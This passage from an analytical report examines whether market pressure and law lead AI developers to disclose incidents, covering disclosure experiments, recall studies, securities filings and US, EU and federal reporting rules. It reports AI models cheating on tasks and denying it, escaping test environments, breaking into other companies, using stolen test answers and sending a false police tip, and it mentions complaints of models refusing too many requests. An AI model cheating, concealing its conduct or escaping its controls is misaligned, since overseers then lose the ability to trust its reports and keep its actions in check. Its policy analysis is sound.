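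Independent testers also do much of the testing that rivals could do on released models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes safety results for 78 models, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with outside evaluators, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about how independent such evaluators are.

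Competitors have had more influence by admitting their own failures. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its records. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that all four tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet came from the same outside partner. That partner, Irregular, also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models hacked other companies. Ortutay reports that Irregular traced Meta's case to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's disclosure gave every other Irregular customer a specific reason to check its own tests, without accusing anyone.

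A competitor's admission could have told Google and Meta where to look for their own incidents, but in both cases it took journalists to make the incident public. Google confirmed its break-ins 50 days after Anthropic's announcement, and only after a newspaper had asked. It is unclear when Google first knew, and it may have spent some of that time investigating or warning the affected companies. Meta's disclosure also followed a press report.

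## Whether buyers and investors reward candor

Rivals have rarely exposed each other's failures, so the case for safety competition depends heavily on its other premise, that buyers reward a company for disclosing its own incidents, or at least distrust one that says nothing. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory games, consumer experiments and product recalls. It suggests that admitting a failure often does less damage than having someone else reveal it. But people are also less suspicious of silence than they should be, and investors sometimes punish the company that discloses first.

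### How far people distrust silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in a laboratory game. A sender learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for a more accurate guess, while senders earned more for a higher guess. If both reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

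Senders showed high numbers but often hid low ones, and receivers who saw no number guessed too high. Senders predicted those guesses accurately on average, so hiding a low number made sense. For example, suppose senders hide every 1 and 2, so the right guess when no number is shown is 1.5. If receivers guess 2.2 instead, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

Receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback on what silent senders were hiding. Buyers of AI systems rarely get such feedback, since most hidden incidents presumably stay hidden. Their problem is also harder because they don't know whether a silent company has an incident to report, whereas the receivers knew that the sender had a number. The loss a silent company suffers from suspicion (u in the decision rule) is therefore probably well below what unraveling predicts. It may have grown since the summer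 of 2026, as press reports revealed break-ins by Meta's and Google's models.

### Confessing before someone else tells

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when people or companies reveal their own wrongdoing before a third party does. Experiments usually compare readers who learn of a misdeed from the culprit with readers who learn of it from somebody else. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, also tested what a confession should contain.

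In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. Some students learned of the donation from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In further versions, the politician also explained why he was going public or how his team had found the donation. In every version, he had returned the money. His hypocrisy makes him a fair parallel to a developer that advertises safety and then has an incident.

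Confessing without an explanation hardly changed how carefully students thought he had considered the morality of the case. They rated him 4.9 out of 9, compared with 4.7 when the committee broke the news. The score rose to 6.3 when he explained why he had confessed and to 6.5 when he explained how his team had found the problem. These scores show whether students absorbed the message but don't directly measure trust. However, when Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled this experiment with five similar ones, both kinds of explanation made culprits such as doctors and politicians seem more trustworthy and credible, though not more expert.

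Anthropic's first post in July 2026 explained how and why the company had searched its records. On this evidence, the explanation should have made Anthropic look more honest but no more competent. That would help more with customers who worry about being misled than with those who worry that the model will break into something.

Disclosing an incident can also look self-serving. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that stealing thunder, or disclosing a crisis before others do, was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Some Korean consumers in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) regarded self-disclosure as selfish crisis management. A developer that ends its incident report by listing how its case differed from a rival's makes its attempt to persuade easier to notice, and may lose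 some of the credit for disclosing.

In experiments with consumers, companies that started with a poor reputation suffered considerably less damage when they revealed bad news themselves, because doing so made them seem more trustworthy. For companies with a good reputation, it made no difference who revealed the news. Earlier research on car recalls raised the possibility that a good reputation makes a failure more damaging. If both effects carry over to AI, the developers best known for safety would lose more from an incident than other developers and gain less by disclosing it themselves.

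The benefit of disclosing first may also depend on the kind of failure. Another consumer experiment found that when a product had caused harm, disclosing the problem was no better for the company than being exposed, but disclosure did help when the company had done something immoral. A model that escapes a badly configured test looks more like a case of product harm. Hiding the escape would look more like immoral conduct, but by then the company has usually lost the chance to disclose first.

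Trust also doesn't always turn into sales. *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* reports experiments on food products. People who saw a brand volunteer a drawback of one product had more trust in another of its products than did people who saw the brand promote itself. The first group was also more willing to buy, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The gain in trust was smaller when the drawback was unexpected. Few buyers expected AI models under test to break into other companies, so the first developers to admit that this had happened may have earned less trust than later ones will.

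These experiments compare self-disclosure with exposure by somebody else, but a company may also hope that nobody ever finds out. Even a clear advantage for self-disclosure would therefore not show that a company should confess. Suppose that exposure would lose a developer $40 million in business and disclosing first would reduce this to $30 million, so that L is 40 and B is 10 in the decision rule. Without a concealment penalty, the threshold is 30/40, so the developer should disclose only if the chance of discovery is above 75%. The experiments also provide little evidence about the concealment penalty, because participants who hear the news from a third party don't necessarily learn that the culprit had tried to hide it.

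### Why investors may punish speed

Investors don't always reward a company for acting early. In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) compared proactive product recalls with more passive ones. They used an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change expected from the wider market's movement. Proactive recalls reduced the company's value more, regardless of the type of company or product.

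Chen and colleagues suggest that investors take a proactive recall as a sign that the defect is severe. Investors know the company has a better idea of how bad the defect is than they do, so if it acts quickly, they infer that the likely consequences left it no choice.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all incidents are serious and will cost the company $80 million each, and half are minor and will cost $20 million each. Suppose also that companies promptly announce 80% of the serious ones, because they have to, but only 30% of the minor ones, and announce the rest late.

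| When the company announces | Chance that the incident is serious | Loss investors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Promptly | 73% | $64 million |
| Late | 22% | $33 million |

A company that promptly announces a minor incident loses $64 million in value at first, though the true cost is $20 million. If it had waited, investors would have expected a cost of only $33 million. This is almost the reverse of unraveling, in which investors treat silence as the bad sign. The two differ because unraveling assumes that a disclosure settles the facts. Investors could infer nothing from the timing of a complete and checkable incident report, but first reports are seldom complete. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to add damaging details to theirs.

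A less troubling explanation for the recall results may be that companies act fastest on their worst defects. In that case, investors were right to expect larger losses and were not penalizing candor. An event study can't easily separate the two explanations, because companies choose how to handle a recall partly based on facts that researchers never see. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. Among Chinese companies, passive recalls did more damage than proactive ones, and across 296 recalls in several industries, the choice of strategy had no confirmed effect.

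The order in which companies announce recalls also affects how much stock-market value they lose. Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, studied decades of car recalls and found that most came in clusters. The stock-market penalty was as much as 67% larger for the company that started a cluster than for those that followed, which gives each company a reason to wait for another to go first.

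The AI disclosures of July and August 2026 look like such a cluster. OpenAI had to introduce the public to the problem, and Meta could later say that its model had behaved much as others had. The recall result would help explain why no developer voluntarily disclosed a break-in before Hugging Face forced the issue, although some had not yet noticed theirs. It also suggests that having rivals in the same position makes disclosure more damaging for the first company and less so for the next.

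The longer-term evidence is more favorable to candor. *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls* (Liu, Shankar and Yun, 2017) examined both long-term returns and immediate price movements for 280 car recalls between 2005 and 2015. According to the Marketing Science Institute's summary, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, voluntary recalls and efforts to put things right afterwards were best for long-term value.

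This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because a voluntary recall is not quite the same as a proactive one. Both results would make sense if investors marked a company down when it disclosed a problem and gave it credit once the facts were known. An executive whose company is about to go public may not be able to wait that long.

There is little evidence on how AI incidents affect share prices. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) examined five US companies and found an average short-term loss of 21% relative to expected returns. That effect is huge, but the sample is tiny and the companies use AI rather than develop it. The study also doesn't distinguish incidents the companies disclosed from those that others exposed.

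### Customers after the 2026 disclosures

The most direct test would be to check whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained or lost business after disclosing their break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private that summer, so they had no daily share price for an event study. Meta is listed, but it earns most of its money from advertising, and a break-in at one outside company is small relative to that business.

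Sales figures would be hard to interpret too. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nine days apart, which left customers little time to favor one over the other for its candor. Weeks earlier, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Comparing revenue before and after the disclosures wouldn't show whether customers who switched developers that summer were reacting to the break-ins, the government's orders, a better model or a lower price.

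Google offers a slightly better comparison. It didn't confirm its own model's break-ins until 18 September, so for about eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement buyers could have believed that Google had had no such incidents. If many of them had switched to Google and then left after it confirmed the break-ins, that would suggest that buyers punish known incidents and that Google had gained customers by staying silent. But Google sells AI as part of a much larger cloud and office-software business, and companies rarely change such suppliers within eight weeks.

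The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The dispute was over limits on use, not incidents, so it is weak evidence about whether buyers reward candor. It does show that some customers want fewer safety restrictions, as do customers' complaints that Anthropic's models refused too many requests.

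Business buyers at least notice AI incidents. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large organizations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those organizations, 40% had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, or about a third of all those surveyed.

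Executives with that experience should more readily believe that a supplier that discloses no incidents has had some too. But most of the organizations whose leaders heard about an incident didn't change their policy, so knowing about an incident doesn't necessarily lead buyers to ask suppliers tougher questions. IBM, which commissioned the survey, also sells AI governance software and so benefits if the problem looks widespread.

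Developers that never searched their logs look better on a count of incidents, so a buyer who wanted to reward candor would need to ask each developer how it searched, how long it took to notice what it found, and whom it told.

### What companies tell their investors

Listed companies almost never describe AI incidents in their filings, as we would expect them to if investors rewarded candor about incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) searched US securities filings for 307 AI incidents at 21 listed companies. The companies specifically identified four of the incidents, or 1.3%, within a year.

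Chincholikar and Chawla caution that omissions from company filings have to be read in light of materiality. US securities law requires companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A chatbot's harmful answer can be serious for the person who received it and still be too small to affect a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. Leaving it out of a filing is therefore not necessarily concealment and usually doesn't break the law.

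In a larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found much the same. They matched 1,901 incidents to the filings companies made before and after each one. The companies reported 33 of the incidents (1.7%). For another 23 (about 1%), they revised an existing warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved.

Companies instead publish general warnings. In about half the cases, the company had warned investors about that type of risk before the incident or did so in its next filing. This is a generous test, since even a broad sentence about AI errors could count as a warning. Companies that had already given such a warning usually left it unchanged after the incident or revised it without adding anything relevant. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks but did not acknowledge that the risk had already materialized.

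General warnings have become far more common. The share of incidents involving a type of risk absent from the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Tianqi Jiang and co-authors, which found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. So investors may reward a company for warning about a risk, which is much less awkward than disclosing an incident.

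The same gap appears in Britain. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from UK listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained anything substantive about it. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm. Many of these companies use AI but don't develop it, and may have had few incidents to report, so the UK figures are weaker evidence of reluctance to disclose than the US ones.

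The US filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of incidents that harmed society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies tend to mention a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. This is encouraging because the break-ins of 2026 had identifiable victims who could sue or complain, so they are closer to the kind of harm that companies mention. Tesla, whose driver-assistance crashes also have identifiable victims, had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta.

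Neither US study covers OpenAI or Anthropic, the developers that matter most here. The larger study left them out because they were private companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in that study except Alphabet, and Anthropic also ranks high. Both were preparing to go public in September 2026. A US listing would require them to tell investors about material risks, and an incident that is trivial for Alphabet could be material for a company that sells little except AI models and depends on customers trusting them.

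### Staff and safety ratings

A developer's staff are a different audience because many of them may already know about the incident, as they did at Cruise. These employees learn little about the failure from disclosure, but they learn something about their employer if it stays silent. For a company that recruits people partly through its safety reputation, L is therefore small with this audience and K may be large. Unhappy employees can also raise the chance of discovery by talking to reporters or regulators. This should favor disclosure, but Cruise's managers still kept quiet.

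Organizations that rate developers on safety could also reward candor. The best-known rating is probably the Future of Life Institute's index, in which seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators across six areas. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+.

Incident reporting to governments is one of ten indicators in the information sharing area. If all areas counted equally, and all indicators within each area did too, it would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, and raising it from an F to an A would add about 0.07 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. By comparison, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 points. The experts can weight indicators as they like, so the real effect could be larger, but a developer has many easier ways to improve its grade than publishing its failures.

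The new edition also has an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them. Depending on how much weight the experts give to the incident and to the response, a company could be rewarded for handling an incident well or penalized for one that nobody would have known about if it had kept quiet.

Until recently, developers had little incident reporting to show. When the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence in late 2025, it wrote "No information found" beside serious-incident reporting frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It did list reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI described catching criminals and foreign governments misusing their models. Those reports are useful, but they present the developer as vigilant and someone else as the wrongdoer. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing in the summer of 2026, before it had promised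 regular reports on its own models' incidents.

The ratings seem to get companies' attention. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions and that more than half of the nine companies had answered it (five, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Tegmark has an interest in saying so, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, which gives companies that score badly a reason to dismiss its ratings. The summer edition used evidence only up to 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the break-ins or how openly each developer reported them.

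## What the law adds to the cost of hiding an incident

The law can punish concealment when buyers and investors don't. A duty to report adds a fine to the concealment penalty (K in the decision rule), and protecting employees who report incidents raises the chance that outsiders find out (p). But the law can also penalize disclosure, because an honest incident report gives anyone who sues the company much of the evidence they need. As of December 2026, US reporting laws added little to the cost of hiding the kinds of incidents developers had disclosed since July.

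### What the states require

Three states have passed similar laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Each requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition covers four kinds of event:

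- Somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

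SB 53 applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, or have begun training one on that scale. Fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff. These larger developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

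| Law | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforcement due from August 2026 |

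California's fine is small compared with the other sums at stake. In the earlier example, a developer stood to lose $80 million from an incident and another $80 million if it was caught hiding it, so it would disclose only if the chance of discovery was above 50%. A $1 million fine lowers that threshold to 49.7%. The fine would have to be about $18 million before a developer that puts the chance of discovery at 45% would disclose.

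The California deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never searches its logs never has to report. If Anthropic's false police tip had been reportable, the deadline would have run from the day the company found it, ten weeks after the model sent it. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with any duty that applies only when a company does a risk assessment. Unless the law sets a minimum standard for assessments, a company can avoid reporting by doing fewer of them or doing them badly.

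### Why the Hugging Face break-in may not have counted

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and did limited financial damage, which rules out the first three kinds of incident. Arnold and Llerena therefore concentrate on deception. The models had gotten around their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. But they may just have used every available means of solving the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

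OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception, so the break-in arguably satisfied that part of the definition. The remaining condition is the hardest to meet. A break-in that injured no one falls far short of an event that kills 50 people, even if it shows that models have become better at hacking.

California officials later said the incident had not met the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by GovAI, an AI governance think tank. If so, Anthropic probably didn't have to report its models' July break-ins to California either, since it knew of no injuries and said the models had believed they were in a simulation.

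Arnold and Llerena object that the laws get the order of reporting and investigation backwards. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether a model deceived it, but one purpose of a report is to start that investigation. Even when an incident is reportable, the state would learn little from the report, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary.

The Frontier Model Forum worries more about definitions that are too broad. It argues that broad definitions would make serious incidents harder to notice among trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report inconsistently. The second criticism also applies to the existing laws, since two developers could reasonably disagree about what it means for a model to deceive its developer.

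Because of these gaps, state law didn't force most of the 2026 disclosures, which makes them somewhat better evidence about the effect of competition. Arnold and Llerena expect that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Anthropic faced such scrutiny when its July disclosure prompted a congressman to send two letters asking what else it knew.

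The state laws also miss much of the AI in use. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting on openly available models and the agents people build with them. It cites a demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers used such models to power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Without such reporting, buyers might see incidents recorded only for frontier developers' products and wrongly conclude that the alternatives had none.

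### Europe's broader duty

The EU AI Act imposes safety duties on developers that offer models in the EU if those models took at least 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that describes how to comply. Meta has not signed it, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

Under the code, a developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause.

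A break-in at another company fits these categories more easily than it fits the state definition. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. For a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. If the developer in the example expected the full fine for hiding an incident, its threshold would fall from 50% to about 11%. It would presumably expect much less for a first offense, but even a tenth of the maximum would lower the threshold to 36%.

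Few other governments set both a deadline for reporting incidents and a penalty for failing to report them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found only three provisions that do both, and two of them were the EU's.

EU law requires developers to tell regulators about incidents, so a developer can comply fully while its customers learn nothing. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Reporting to a regulator still makes public exposure more likely, because more people then know about the incident. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the Cruise dragging from another government agency.

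### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to design a process for these disclosures.

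On 16 October the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. Such actions can be an incident even if they affect nobody outside the company. An event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident counts as a near miss.

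The federal definition would cover the break-ins and probably OpenAI's posts on the German wiki, none of which clearly met the states' definition. The agencies recommend that developers tell affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer writes that the agencies also want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did, which would make it harder for developers to claim later that they didn't know what happened.

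The guidance carries no fine, but a developer might still hesitate to ignore the White House. The Commerce Department had already ordered Anthropic to suspend a model that year, and losing the right to sell a model would do far more damage than a $1 million penalty. This threat is hard to include in the decision rule because a company can't predict which incidents would lead to a suspension. A developer might even stay quiet to avoid giving the government a reason to intervene.

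Many incidents may still be unreported. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), many researchers at frontier developers think it is possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments happened over the summer.

Progress since October has been slow. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the sharing of incident information as an area for future work. A federal rule under a 2022 law, CIRCIA, will require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks against them. This could expose AI developers, because a victim's report might lead investigators to the model responsible. But Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November.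 At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, still described companies as deciding for themselves how, when and what to report.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the incident reporting rules in all three state laws with a federal system that includes a confidential channel for developers and the public. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that Congress could replace the state laws with a version that might not itself survive review. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot so that lessons from serious incidents would not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

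### When an incident contradicts an advertisement

A state attorney general or a customer might sue a developer for advertising its product as safe when it was not. Such a suit would depend on both what the company told customers and what its product did, so an incident could be evidence that an advertisement was false. Suppose a developer advertises in January that it tests its models only on isolated systems. In April a model escapes and breaks into another company. The developer finds out in May but keeps running the advertisement until it discloses the break-in in July. Its report shows that the claim was wrong and, if the dates are accurate, that the developer kept making it for two months after finding out.

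Silence would protect the developer only until somebody discovered the incident, and each further month of advertising would strengthen the legal case against the developer. Liability for safety claims therefore raises both the loss from the incident (L) and the penalty for concealing it. This favors disclosure only if courts punish knowing deception especially heavily. A developer that had never made the claim about isolated systems would face neither increase, which gives developers another reason to keep their safety claims vague.

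Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a fine of up to $1 million, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. This exception helps with early incident reports, which often contain mistakes, as Anthropic's did.

California also makes a developer's published safety framework binding, with the same maximum fine for each breach. By reporting an incident, a developer may therefore be admitting that it broke its own rules. The developer could reduce that risk by promising less, although California's law specifies which topics a framework must cover and New York's requires more detail.

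Hoefer describes how a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident. In the decision rule, this legal risk works like a negative candor reward. If the developer's own report makes its legal troubles $20 million worse than exposure by an outsider would, B is −20 and the threshold rises from 50% to 100/160, or about 63%.

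That extra cost is smaller when a lawsuit is likely anyway, because plaintiffs can then demand the company's records, as they did in the Benavides case against Tesla. It matters most for incidents that nobody would otherwise have sued over, which are also the easiest to hide.

### Employees who report

An employee can expose an incident that no outsider has noticed. SB 53 protects California staff who assess or manage risk if they tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about their employer's activities. They must have reasonable cause to believe that those activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

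Much of what happened in 2026 would not amount to a catastrophic danger. But California also protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of the law. Kodama and Chen point out that such a violation could include a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a breach of the developer's own safety framework. So the more a developer promises in its framework, the more its staff can safely report when it breaks those promises, which is one way advertising safety could make discovery more likely.

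The protection for risk staff covers reports to officials and colleagues, not to journalists or the injured company. Signatories to the EU code also promise not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities, and EU law has protected employees with EU contracts since August 2026. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protections, although an earlier bill covered the whole industry.

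### Making reports cheaper

Alternatively, a government could reduce the cost of reporting. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors, which limit the legal consequences for a company that reports early and candidly. In the example above, a safe harbor that removed the extra $20 million in legal costs would lower the threshold from 63% back to 50%.

GovAI would combine this leniency with stricter duties. Developers would have to report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, preserve specified data, accept independent investigations of serious cases, and plan how to fix each failure. These duties would make it harder for a company to claim the safe harbor while giving only a partial account. Kolt and colleagues also favor safe harbors, and suggest that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in installments for taking part in good faith.

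A safe harbor harms victims if it stops them from suing. Near misses have no victims, so protecting companies that report them is easier to justify. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near misses. It also suggests that governments support independent databases for checking the industry's reports.

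Confidentiality is the other main proposal. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) recommends a federal reporting hub whose confidentiality Congress would guarantee by law. Contributors could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Arnold and Llerena would let companies report anonymously and in aggregate. For incidents that need urgent work, they suggest a short initial notice followed by a full report. This would also answer the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that tight deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the root cause.

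Confidential reporting can be mandatory. EU aviation rules include both mandatory and voluntary reporting, protect the people who report from punishment, and require identifying details to be removed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes these rules and recommends something similar for AI.

The objection to confidential reporting is that safety competition depends on buyers knowing which company failed. Confidential reports can bring in incidents that companies would have hidden, but they can also replace public disclosures. Suppose telling only the regulator costs the developer in the example $10 million. If the public found out later, the concealment penalty would be $40 million instead of $80 million because the developer could say it had informed the authorities. The table shows the expected cost of each choice in millions of dollars, leaving out fines and safe harbors.

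| Chance that the public finds out | Tell the public | Tell only the regulator | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| 55% | 80 | 76 | 88 |

At 45%, the developer would have told nobody without the confidential channel, so the regulator gains a report. At 55%, the developer would have told the public, but now it tells only the regulator. Whether the channel does more good than harm depends on how many developers are in each position and whether telling a regulator softens the public's reaction. Cruise defended itself in October 2023 by saying it had told regulators, and this went badly, partly because the regulators disputed what Cruise had told them.

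CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, written by a pilot who once reported an airspace violation to NASA's confidential system, argues that confidential AI reports will succeed only if they produce public lessons. Lessons published without names would help other developers fix the same fault but wouldn't help customers choose between developers.

A government could instead publish the reports and limit their use in court. In the US, people who sue for damages over a plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, although they can use the underlying facts. The report is public and names the airline. A similar rule for AI would preserve the pressure from customers and reduce the legal risk, but it would do little to reassure a developer that mainly fears losing customers.
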